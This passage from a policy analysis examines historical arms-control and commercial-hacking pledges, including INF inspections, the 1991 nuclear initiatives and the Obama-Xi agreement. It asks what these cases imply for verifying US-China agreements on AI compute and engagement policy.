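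Neither side had much to gain from cheating. Both still had thousands of long-range nuclear warheads, so a hidden stock of nuclear artillery shells would have added little to their power. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, a study for the American military chiefs had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery, because the shells were expensive and unreliable and more accurate conventional weapons could do most of the same work. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament, later said that Moscow would have retired the Soviet weapons anyway because they were obsolete.

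Both governments also feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and for a time the United States was not sure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow worried especially about its tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Secretly leaving weapons there would have endangered the Soviet government itself.

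The initiatives probably made the cuts larger and faster, although sceptics argue that they only publicised cuts that both countries would have made anyway. The sceptics have some evidence, since the Soviet military had already pulled tactical weapons out of most of the republics by early 1991. But Bush's cuts went deeper than his military chiefs or his national security adviser had proposed, and he hoped that Moscow would copy them. In Kydd's model, however, giving up weapons that nobody wants is a weak signal of honesty, because a cheat would give them up too.

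Corin estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service, which he calls the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals up to that time. He cites figures from Joshua Handler, a Princeton researcher, for the stocks before and after:

| Country | Tactical weapons in 1991 | Tactical weapons in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 |

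The size of the Soviet tactical arsenal at the start is very uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives estimates from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, a gap larger than the whole American tactical arsenal at the time. Even the American figures don't fully agree. The United States had pledged to eliminate its entire stock of one type of missile warhead. Handler put that stock at 850, but government documents show that the United States had dismantled 1,170 of these warheads by 1997.

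Some of the cuts were easier to confirm than others. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine kept their promise to send all Soviet tactical weapons back to Russia by July 1992. The United States finished its withdrawals that year and in 2003 destroyed the last of the weapons it had promised to eliminate. It is less clear what Russia did with the weapons on its own soil. Moscow said in 2000 that it had "fully and consistently" carried out its initiatives, but in 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not stated publicly whether it had eliminated several types of warhead.

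In 2007 a Russian general, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that Russia had removed all tactical weapons from its ground forces and had cut them by 50% in the air force, 60% in missile defence and 30% on nuclear submarines. Yeltsin had promised to eliminate half of the air-defence warheads, half of the air force's stock and a third of the sea-based weapons. By the general's figures, Russia had met the air force target, exceeded the air-defence target and fallen slightly short at sea. But nobody outside Russia could check his figures, and he did not say how many of the withdrawn weapons Russia had destroyed.

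The State Department left its complaint out of its 2017 compliance report. The complaint had concerned missing information and was not evidence of a hidden arsenal. The available evidence is consistent with both substantial compliance by Russia and several hundred undestroyed warheads in storage.

### The Obama-Xi pledge on commercial hacking

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on 25 September 2015 that neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so both countries could still hack each other for military and political secrets.

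China had much to gain from breaking its promise. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015), the American security company FireEye said that China used commercial espionage to support its economic growth, and that state-backed hackers generally faced little risk and few consequences. A stolen design could save one Chinese firm years of research, but no single theft would decide the rivalry between the two countries.

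Hackers leave more traces than weapons laboratories do, and they leave them on the victim's computers, so private companies can collect evidence without the other government's permission. FireEye looks for clues such as the language settings in the malware and the hours when the hackers work. It admits that it never has a "smoking gun" and has to build its case from many small pieces.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) applies this method to 72 groups that the company suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. It counts 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them into American organisations' networks. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016), a Reuters report, said that break-ins had fallen by 90% in two years and that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

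FireEye itself was more cautious, because the timing doesn't fit the pledge very well. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. There was another drop shortly before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought might have been meant to avoid bad publicity. It gave three main reasons for the longer decline:

- Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources for private jobs.
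- Public reports had exposed Chinese hacking since early 2013. The New York Times described a break-in aimed at its own reporters that January, and a report the next month traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit.
- The United States had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and by September 2015 it was preparing sanctions.

The effect of the sanctions threat is hard to separate from that of the pledge. A week before Xi arrived, Obama warned of measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship if China did not resolve the hacking problem. China may have made the promise, and kept it, to avoid sanctions.

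FireEye could only count the break-ins it found, so the 90% fall could also mean that hackers had become more careful. One group adopted tools with anti-detection features after a public report exposed its old ones, and FireEye described the remaining threat as "more focused". Still, the company found no coordinated change in methods across the groups, so stealth is unlikely to explain most of the fall. FireEye also had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. In 2016 it cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, and International Business Times UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* linked the cut to the drop in Chinese attacks.

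The hacking never stopped completely. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. It is difficult to say whether these break-ins violated the pledge, because several involved navigation technology or American military projects, which could serve the Chinese armed forces, Chinese companies or both. A Google Cloud threat profile describes another such case, a group that has spied on engineering, transport and defence organisations since at least 2013 to help modernise China's navy. Verifying the pledge required knowing who would use the stolen files, as well as detecting the break-ins.

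The US government later concluded that China had broken its 2015 commitment. In November 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative reported that China was still hacking American companies to take their trade secrets. A month later, the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with a hacking campaign that allegedly ran from 2006 to 2018 in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that this violated the commitment. An indictment is only an accusation, and the Trade Representative was making the case for tariffs on China at the time. But if the charges are right, some of the theft continued through the period of apparent restraint.

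### Why did some promises hold better than others?

The cases differ most clearly in whether each side wanted the restraint for its own reasons. In 1991, Washington and Moscow both had weapons they were glad to be rid of, while in 1972 only Washington did. China's reasons for restraint in 2015 came partly from American pressure, which could weaken or stop working.

| Promise | Own reasons for restraint | Traces of cheating | What a cheat could gain |
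|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Strong in Washington, weak in Moscow | Few until an accident | New weapons, but no decisive edge |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Strong on both sides | Few inside Russia | Very little |
| Commercial hacking | Partly a product of American threats | Many, but the purpose was often unclear | Steady commercial gains |

Whether cheating leaves traces seems to matter less than one might expect. Hidden nuclear warheads would have been about as hard to find as hidden anthrax, yet the nuclear promises were kept much better. Evidence of cheating helps only if the injured side can use it. After the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, the United States suspected a breach within a year but could neither prove it nor make the Soviet Union stop. In the hacking case, it could name individual officers and threaten sanctions, and the number of break-ins fell.

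Three cases are too few to separate these influences properly. They are also a limited guide to AI, because cheating did not bring a decisive advantage in any of them. Even the Soviet biological programme, one of the largest in history, never let Moscow dictate terms to the United States, which still had its nuclear deterrent. The cases probably share this feature because governments are more willing to accept an unchecked promise when they can tolerate being cheated. A good record for such promises would therefore tell us little about AI, where one breach could be fatal.

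Some AI promises seem more like the nuclear initiatives than others. Neither the United States nor China should want a computer to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons whatever the other does. A promise to hold back frontier AI would be different, because companies in both countries want to build better models, and a government that expected the winner to gain lasting power would be strongly tempted to let them.

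### Does the biological case count against AI agreements?

In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports talks with Beijing but warns against signing anything. It gives two historical examples. Japan openly left the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. According to R Street, honest countries held back under the Biological Weapons Convention while the Soviet Union built a vast secret arsenal. R Street expects the same from an AI treaty, because it thinks outsiders could not tell a compliant research programme from one that was cheating.

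The United States publicly accused Moscow of the breach in 1980 and repeated the charge throughout the decade, so R Street is wrong to call the breach "invisible" and to say the compliant countries "never saw the defection coming". R Street is right about its scale, however, which turned out to be greater than even the Americans had alleged.

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons also did little to restrain the United States, which had ended its programme more than two years before signing and would probably have had no biological weapons in the 1970s anyway. The Soviet Union had also decided to expand its programme before the signing. Without the treaty, there would probably have been the same imbalance, but the Soviet programme would have been legal and the United States would have had less to accuse Moscow of. Yeltsin ended the programme by promising that Russia would obey the treaty.

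The case shows that signing a treaty will not stop a government that wants the banned weapons and can hide them. This is a strong argument against an AI limit that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against a limit with working inspections, because the biological treaty never had any. R Street's conclusion therefore depends on its claim that AI cannot be verified. Mahley's comparison of chemical plants with biological laboratories suggests testing that claim by asking whether the restricted activity needs large, recognisable sites. The answer could differ between training a frontier model, which takes a great deal of compute, and using a finished one.

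In one respect, AI is a harder case than biological weapons, the example R Street uses. The United States gave up those weapons because it had decided it could do without them, so Soviet cheating did it fairly little harm. It has made no such decision about frontier AI. If American companies obeyed a limit that Chinese companies secretly ignored, the United States would lose something it still wants.

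## How did the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's weapons?

The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections. But that same year, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on nuclear missiles that each could check without entering the other country. Fifteen years later, they let each other's inspectors live at the gates of missile factories.

### Counting from space

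President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. According to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research went into ways of checking compliance without access to the other side's territory. Both agreements relied on national technical means, the satellites, sensors and intercepts that a state uses to watch another state without its help.

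The negotiators mostly limited things they could count by satellite. A missile silo is a large shaft that takes a long time to dig and cannot be moved, and a missile submarine has to come into port. But satellite images could not show how many spare missiles were in storage or how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The Interim Agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the United States was then fitting its missiles with several warheads, each with its own target. Both arsenals could keep growing while the number of launchers stayed within the limit.

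Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. A state that jammed a satellite or stretched a camouflage net over a new silo would break the agreement, even if it had no extra missiles. The one exception, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, was that neither side had to change its current construction or assembly practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could keep it.

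Satellite photographs could clearly show new construction without settling what it was for. The Interim Agreement banned work on additional fixed launchers for land-based long-range missiles after 1 July 1972, and American analysts later saw the Soviet Union digging new silos. The Soviet government said these were command posts for launching other missiles. The United States eventually accepted this, but the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the silos among alleged Soviet violations.

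### The INF Treaty, step by step

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan (1987), in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, recalled that he had first proposed this "zero option" in November 1981. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling. If a state may keep 100 missiles, its rival has to count them all to detect a 101st, but if it may keep none, finding a single missile is enough to show a breach.

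The two governments began by exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. The lists included missiles in storage, which satellites could not count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* gives 689 intermediate-range missiles for the United States and 826 for the Soviet Union. The treaty also covered missiles with shorter ranges.

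Inspectors then checked the lists in baseline inspections. In the 60 days from 1 July 1988, American teams carried out 114 of them, covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to an official American history posted online by the Federation of American Scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities* describes Soviet inspectors travelling around the United States with tape measures, scales and Polaroid cameras, and quotes an American officer saying the job was "basically to count and record".

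The third step was to destroy the missiles while the other side watched. The Soviet Union began on 22 July 1988 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. Crews cut up, burned, blew up or launched the missiles, depending on the type. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the total as 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The owner could first remove the nuclear device and the guidance system, so inspectors confirmed that the missiles were destroyed, but not that the nuclear explosives were. When a base had no more missiles, inspectors could return for a "closeout" visit to confirm this.

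To make it harder to bring missiles back later, each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and fewer after that. A team of up to ten flew to an agreed airport and did not have to name the site until after it arrived. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. Inspectors had 24 hours on site, and eight more if the host agreed. They could guard the exits, search vehicles, and look inside any building or container big enough to hold a banned missile.

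The host also had the right to send escorts everywhere with the inspectors. The escorts took the photographs, using the inspectors' instant cameras so that each side got a print straight away. Both sides signed the measurements. If a question remained, the inspectors wrote it down, attached the photographs and took the record home. These rules are in the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The inspectors only reported facts. No international body ruled on their findings, and each government judged for itself whether the other was complying.

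Inspectors could visit only the places that the treaty covered. In March 1990, it emerged that East Germany secretly had 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type of missile that the treaty banned. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect and so no longer had to declare or destroy them. This explanation did not satisfy the Bush administration. By then, Soviet and American teams had carried out hundreds of inspections without finding the missiles, because none were at the declared sites.

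### At the factory gates

The treaty also banned new production, which was hardest to check at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. The factory there had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that was allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, so American negotiators worried that SS-20s could leave the factory inside SS-25 canisters.

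The solution was to keep inspectors at the factory gate. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official history, explains that each side could station up to 30 people at one factory for up to 13 years. They watched the exits day and night and patrolled the fence, but could not go inside. This worked because the Votkinsk plant had only one portal, with one road and one railway line, and a missile could not leave any other way without someone noticing.

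Soviet inspectors did the same job at Magna, Utah, where a private company, Hercules, had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The United States had no missile that posed the same problem as the SS-25, but it accepted monitors at Magna so that both countries would be monitored in the same way.

### How to tell two missiles apart through a closed canister

The inspectors only had to confirm that an SS-25 wasn't an SS-20, which they could do without knowing how it worked. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25, and this 20-centimetre difference was enough to tell the missiles apart.

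At Votkinsk, the Americans measured each canister from the outside and could look inside eight a year. The factory did not know which ones they would choose. Suppose, for illustration, that it shipped 80 missiles a year. If one of them was an SS-20, eight random checks would have only a 10% chance of finding it. If 20 were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 91%. Spot checks like these can miss a single missile, but they are likely to expose cheating on a scale large enough to matter.

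The United States also built a large X-ray machine, CargoScan, to examine every missile that left. The Soviet Union agreed but wanted the machine to show only the missile's dimensions. The two sides wrote similar limits into a 1989 agreement on procedures, the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (Federation of American Scientists). For example, if the Soviet Union installed an X-ray machine at Magna, it would first have to explain which design features stopped the machine from imaging forbidden parts of a missile. Either host could also have equipment removed if that equipment could do anything unrelated to the treaty.

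At former SS-20 bases that now held SS-25s, inspectors counted neutrons instead. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons, which pass through a closed canister. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured a known example of each type, with Soviet escorts confirming the readings. These became the benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes what happened on later visits:

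- If a missile's reading was within 50% of the benchmark, it counted as permitted.
- If the reading was further off, the host had to open the canister.
- Whatever the readings, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

A margin of 50% sounds generous, but three warheads should give off roughly three times as many neutrons as one.

The Soviet Union needed to be sure that the detector wasn't recording anything else, so the Americans had to bring three at the start. The Soviet side chose one to buy and study, and it could partly dismantle the other two with the Americans present. Between visits, the detectors stayed in sealed containers in a store that neither side could open alone.

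The United States also used satellites to check these bases. Six times in the treaty's first year, Soviet crews moved the SS-25s there into the open at American request and left them out for 12 hours, with the garage roofs open, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. SALT had only forbidden the two countries to hide things from satellites, but now the Soviet Union was actively displaying its missiles to them.

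### The X-ray dispute of 1990

These procedures nearly broke down in March 1990. The Americans had declared CargoScan ready in February, but Soviet officials objected to details such as the storage of data on magnetic tape. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. The two sides moved the railcar into a building in the American compound and watched it together for more than a week.

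Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviet side feared for the missile's solid fuel as well as its design secrets. In his account, the Americans asked on 9 March to see inside the canister, as the treaty allowed, and could make out three stages by flashlight. The missile then left without a scan. Two more missiles left that day after manual inspections.

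Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) described this as probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Experts from both capitals spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns, and by the end of the month the machine was scanning missiles. The argument remained technical because the Americans had an older method to fall back on and both governments wanted the treaty to survive. It might have gone differently if either government had wanted to leave the treaty.

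### What did Reagan mean by "trust, but verify"?

At the signing ceremony in December 1987, Reagan said "trust but verify" in Russian and then in English. Mikhail Gorbachev told him, "You repeat that at every meeting", and the audience laughed, according to UPI (1987).

The Russian proverb is slightly odd, since someone who trusted completely would have no reason to check. The Los Angeles Times' *Historic Missile Treaty Signed* took Reagan to be referring to the treaty's strict provisions against cheating. On this reading, having American inspectors there made him willing to strike a deal with a government he only partly trusted. As in the earlier example of early warning, the checks reduced the amount of trust the deal needed.

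The slogan also had a use at home. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece of the time, argued that on-site inspection had to be a mainstay of the treaty for political reasons. Reagan and others had told Americans for years that nobody could verify the earlier treaties, so his own had to look different. This seems partly right, and 30 inspectors at a factory gate did look good on television. But they were also needed for verification, because no satellite could have ruled out an SS-20 inside a closed SS-25 canister.

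By the end of May 1991, both countries had destroyed all the missiles they had declared. Over the inspection period, the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540, according to the US government's International Information Programs.

### What happened when one side cheated?

In 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new missile-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. This one was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

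The United States thus knew about the radar years before it could work, which is about as much as monitoring can achieve. But the Soviet Union kept building it until 1987 and admitted only in October 1989 that it broke the treaty. By then, Washington had said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and Gorbachev wanted better relations. The photographs had given the United States a strong case, but the Soviet Union gave up the radar because keeping it would have done too much political harm.

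The second case, a dispute over the INF Treaty, ended worse. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty banned, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. The Moscow Times (2017) quoted an American source as saying that Russia had deployed it. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that nobody had formally notified Russia of a problem, and a senior Russian senator called the allegations part of an information war.

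The American case depended on combining two sets of tests. The United States said it had tracked the missile flying more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could be legal alone, since the treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test stand for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. But if it was the same missile, Russia had a mobile weapon with a banned range. *The Moratorium That Was None*, an analysis of the dispute, concludes that outsiders cannot confirm this from unclassified data, because Washington has never published the details of how and where it watched the tests.

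Inspectors could not settle the dispute over the missile, because their right to visit had expired in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. At Votkinsk, both sides had signed the same measurements of the same railcar. This time the United States relied on secret evidence, and Russia denied the accusation. The United States announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended that August with Russia still in possession of the missile.

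The United States detected the breach in both cases, but detection alone did not restore compliance. The Soviet Union gave way because it wanted something the United States could withhold, while Russia evidently thought its missile was worth more than the treaty.

### Leaving openly

A state can also escape a limit without cheating, by leaving the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Warships were easy to count, and the limits appeared to work for about a decade. In December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave, and two years later it was no longer bound by the limits.

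The R Street Institute argues that the other countries had by then planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. It blames this failure partly on the difficulty of verification. But that difficulty can't explain Japan's exit, since Japan announced it. Inspections can't stop a government from openly leaving a treaty. The other members can only insist on a notice period and use that time, and here they had two years to start building.

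### Which features of missiles does AI share?

Missiles could be counted because they were big, they came out of a few factories, each type had fixed dimensions, and a new type took years to develop. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that all the classic methods of verification rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They think AI has no equivalent because nobody can measure a model and reliably predict whether it will do something harmful. Researchers are trying to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, but these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

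Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, repeat three contrasts between nuclear weapons and AI from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments developed nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need extensive physical infrastructure, whereas AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. AI also changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before the negotiators finish it.

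The first contrast matters less than it seems, because Soviet inspectors stood at the gate of the Magna factory even though a private company owned it. The second is only partly right, since a finished model is just a file but training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute. The third seems the most serious, because the inspectors at Votkinsk could use the same 20-centimetre measurement year after year, and inspectors of AI would have nothing as stable to measure.

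| What made missiles countable | Chips and data centres | Finished AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Large objects | Shared by data centres, not by single chips | Lacking |
| Few factories | Shared, since few plants make the best chips | Lacking, since anyone with the file can copy it |
| Fixed features to measure | Partly shared, through chip numbers and power use | Lacking, with no agreed test of danger |
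| Slow change | Partly shared, since buildings take time but chips improve quickly | Lacking |

Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest compute as something states could measure. They limit their proposal to military AI, where they suspect compute is more closely related to danger than elsewhere. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test and offer no data for it. A small model that picks targets could be more dangerous than a large one that plans supply routes, which gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis.

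Naval tonnage, which R Street argues has no equivalent in AI, was only a rough measure of a navy's strength. The number of launchers, which SALT limited, was also a rough measure of nuclear strength, and it got worse as each missile carried more warheads. A limit on compute would have the same weakness. Better algorithms let each chip do more, so the two governments would have to keep revising the limit.

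## Did engagement policies bring the convergence they were expected to bring?

The American inspectors at Votkinsk took the Soviet Union's aims as given and checked its missiles. A government can also try to change a rival's aims, so that the rival will one day want to keep its promises. Engagement is a policy of expanding trade and contact with a rival and including it in more institutions. Convergence is the expectation that the rival's policies or political system will grow more like one's own.

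A state can engage with a rival for the trade alone. If it engages because it expects convergence, it may accept more risk, since it thinks the rival will become more trustworthy over the years. It may then make concessions now that it could not otherwise justify. If it is wrong, it will have strengthened a rival that it still cannot trust.

### What did American leaders expect of China?

In November 1999 the United States and China agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for trade between its members and settles their disputes. Congress then had to decide whether to give China permanent normal trade relations, the tariff treatment that other members already had. President Bill Clinton sent Congress the bill on 8 March 2000 and argued for it the same day in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000).

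Clinton made his biggest promises about markets. He called the agreement a "one-way street", since China would open its markets while the United States only had to keep its own as open as they already were. He said Chinese tariffs would fall by half or more in five years, and American companies could sell in China without having to move their factories there, sell through the Chinese government or hand over valuable technology. In his *Letter to Congress Advocating Granting China Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2000), he described the agreement as enforceable.

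Clinton was more careful about rules. He said that, for the first time, an international body would review some of China's most important decisions and could issue binding rulings on them. Opponents said China would break its promises. Clinton answered that other countries could be accused of the same thing, and mentioned the long disputes over bananas and beef. He thought a system of rules that 135 nations had accepted was still better than none.

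Clinton's political argument was that the Communist Party had power over people partly because the state was their employer, landlord and shopkeeper. Foreign competition would shrink state-owned firms, and more people would work for private or foreign ones. They would depend less on the government, know more about the world and "demand a greater say". He expected the internet to speed this up and joked that China's attempts to control it were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall.

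Clinton also hedged. He said WTO membership would not create a free society in China overnight, or guarantee that China would play by global rules or choose political reform. A week earlier, in his *March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had admitted that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. His main claim was that letting China in would move it in the right direction faster than shutting it out.

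Five years later, in *Whither China* (2005), Deputy Secretary of State Robert Zoellick declared the first stage a success. He said China had joined the world, and the question now was how it would use its influence. He urged it to become a "responsible stakeholder", a country that benefits from the international system and also works to sustain it. That meant, for example, stopping the theft of intellectual property, explaining its military spending and helping to end the crisis in Darfur. President Hu Jintao had promised the week before to crack down on intellectual property theft. Zoellick welcomed the promise but noted that there were no results yet.

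He was blunter than Clinton about politics. "Closed politics cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society," he said, because richer citizens would want more say in their future. He thought the Communist Party could not keep its monopoly on power through economic growth and nationalism.

### Markets, rules and political rights

These speeches contain three separate expectations: that China would open its markets, accept international rules and become politically freer. Critics and defenders of engagement often treat them as one, although the results for each were quite different.

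Much of the evidence on markets and rules comes from *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019), in which Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, defends engagement. He points out that Chinese tariffs were much lower by then than in the 1990s, and that they fell most after China joined the WTO. Other barriers changed less. On an index of restrictions on services trade, China's barriers fell in eight of 22 sectors between 2014 and 2018, rose in ten and stayed the same in four. Most of the increases were small, except in telecommunications, and the average across sectors fell slightly.

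Johnston accepts that China still protected intellectual property weakly, stole technology and regulated foreign firms in ways that broke WTO rules. The US Trade Representative reported in 2018 that China used ownership rules and licences to press American companies to hand over technology, though Clinton had said they would no longer have to. According to the United States, China also broke its 2015 promise to stop commercial hacking. In January 2018 the Trade Representative said that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO", according to Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018).

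China therefore seems to have opened its markets most in ways that foreigners could measure. Tariffs are published, and exporters find out at the border whether China applies them. There is no such record when an official hints that a company must share a design to get a licence. But the reason may be that Beijing cared less about tariffs than about acquiring technology, rather than that tariffs are easier to measure.

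Johnston argues that there is no single "rules-based order" for China to accept or reject. Different rules govern territory, trade, arms control and political rights, and some conflict. He finds that China strongly supports the rules on sovereignty and the central role of the United Nations, moderately supports the trade rules, and opposes the rules on citizens' political rights. China often invokes sovereignty to resist criticism of its human rights record.

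In 1997 Clinton listed six areas in which engagement should draw China in: security partnerships, trade, arms control, action against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston judges that by 2019 China supported the existing rules more than before in all of these except human rights. The list left out the law of the sea, where Johnston calls China an obvious outlier. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China rejected the ruling.

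More support than in 1997 is a fairly low standard, and Johnston's evidence doesn't show that engagement caused the change. China may have joined in where the rules happened to suit it. If so, its general reputation for keeping or breaking rules is a poor guide to what it would do under an AI agreement, and Washington would learn more from China's interest in that particular agreement.

Engagement fell furthest short of expectations in politics. Johnston, citing a large dataset on democracy, finds essentially no change in China's political and civil rights over the years of engagement, and considerable regression in some areas under Xi Jinping, above all the mass internment of Uyghurs. In his 2000 speech, Clinton quoted a letter from Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, who called the WTO agreement the best long-term hope for China. In 2021 a Hong Kong court gave Lee a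 suspended prison sentence for his part in a protest.

As Clinton expected, Chinese people became much richer, and hundreds of millions of them went online. Johnston argues that many also became more liberal. In the surveys he cites, educated young people in cities, people with experience of the outside world and employees of joint ventures tend to hold more liberal and less nationalistic views than others. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people who are already liberal may be more likely to travel or work for a foreign firm. But even if contact with the outside world changed people's views, the Party did not share power with them, and it censored the internet that Clinton thought nobody could control.

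### Was political change ever the aim?

The American government declared the policy a failure in its National Security Strategy of December 2017. It said it had assumed that bringing rivals into international institutions and trade would make them trustworthy partners, and that this had mostly proved false. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) identifies two assumptions behind the policy: that engagement would make China more liberal, and that shared long-term interests would lead to cooperation.

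Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former Obama administration officials, published the best-known version of the argument, "The China Reckoning", in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2018. According to ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a 'Reckoning'?*, they argued that administrations of both parties had been too confident that they could mould China to their liking. Opening the economy had not opened the political system, they argued, and China had not accepted a US-led security order. Both men later became senior officials for China policy under President Joe Biden, so this view outlasted the administration that first adopted it.

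The journalist James Mann had raised this possibility years earlier, asking what would happen if China grew rich, joined the world economy fully and still repressed organised dissent, according to Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018).

Johnston replied that the critics had caricatured the policy. In his reading, American officials expected trade to make Chinese society more liberal, but they thought the government would change only under continued outside pressure, if at all. He quotes Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, who said in 1997 that political progress was "by no means inevitable", and Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, who said that bringing China into the WTO was not by itself a human rights policy. In practice, human rights were a low priority. Official summaries partly support him. In *Assistant Secretary of State Roth May 9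 Speech on China* (2000), the State Department's top official for East Asia gave the objective as a "strong, stable, prosperous and open China". That phrase does not mention democracy, although "open" could mean several things.

The two speeches fit Johnston's account less well. Clinton predicted in March 2000 that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". Johnston refers to this speech in a note but does not discuss that sentence. He discusses Zoellick's line about closed politics, and says Zoellick was not predicting that political reform was inevitable. But it is hard not to read the line as that prediction, since Zoellick said, without giving a date, that the existing system "cannot" last and is "simply not sustainable".

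Both sides are partly right. Campbell and Ratner are right that leaders of both parties expected China to become freer and said so with some confidence. But Johnston is right that those leaders did not make this the test of the policy and did little to bring it about. Their forecast helped to sell a policy with other aims, such as exports and China's cooperation abroad.

The forecast was also very hard to disprove, because nobody said by what year China should have changed and Clinton counted even repression as evidence that the policy was working. He argued that China's crackdown on the internet proved how real the changes were, and was therefore a reason to speed up China's entry.

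The United States gave up some of its leverage at the start. Until then, China's normal trade status had come up for renewal every year, and Congress could vote to end it. Granting permanent status removed that yearly decision and was the opposite of the small steps Jervis had recommended. But the annual votes had done little for human rights in China either.

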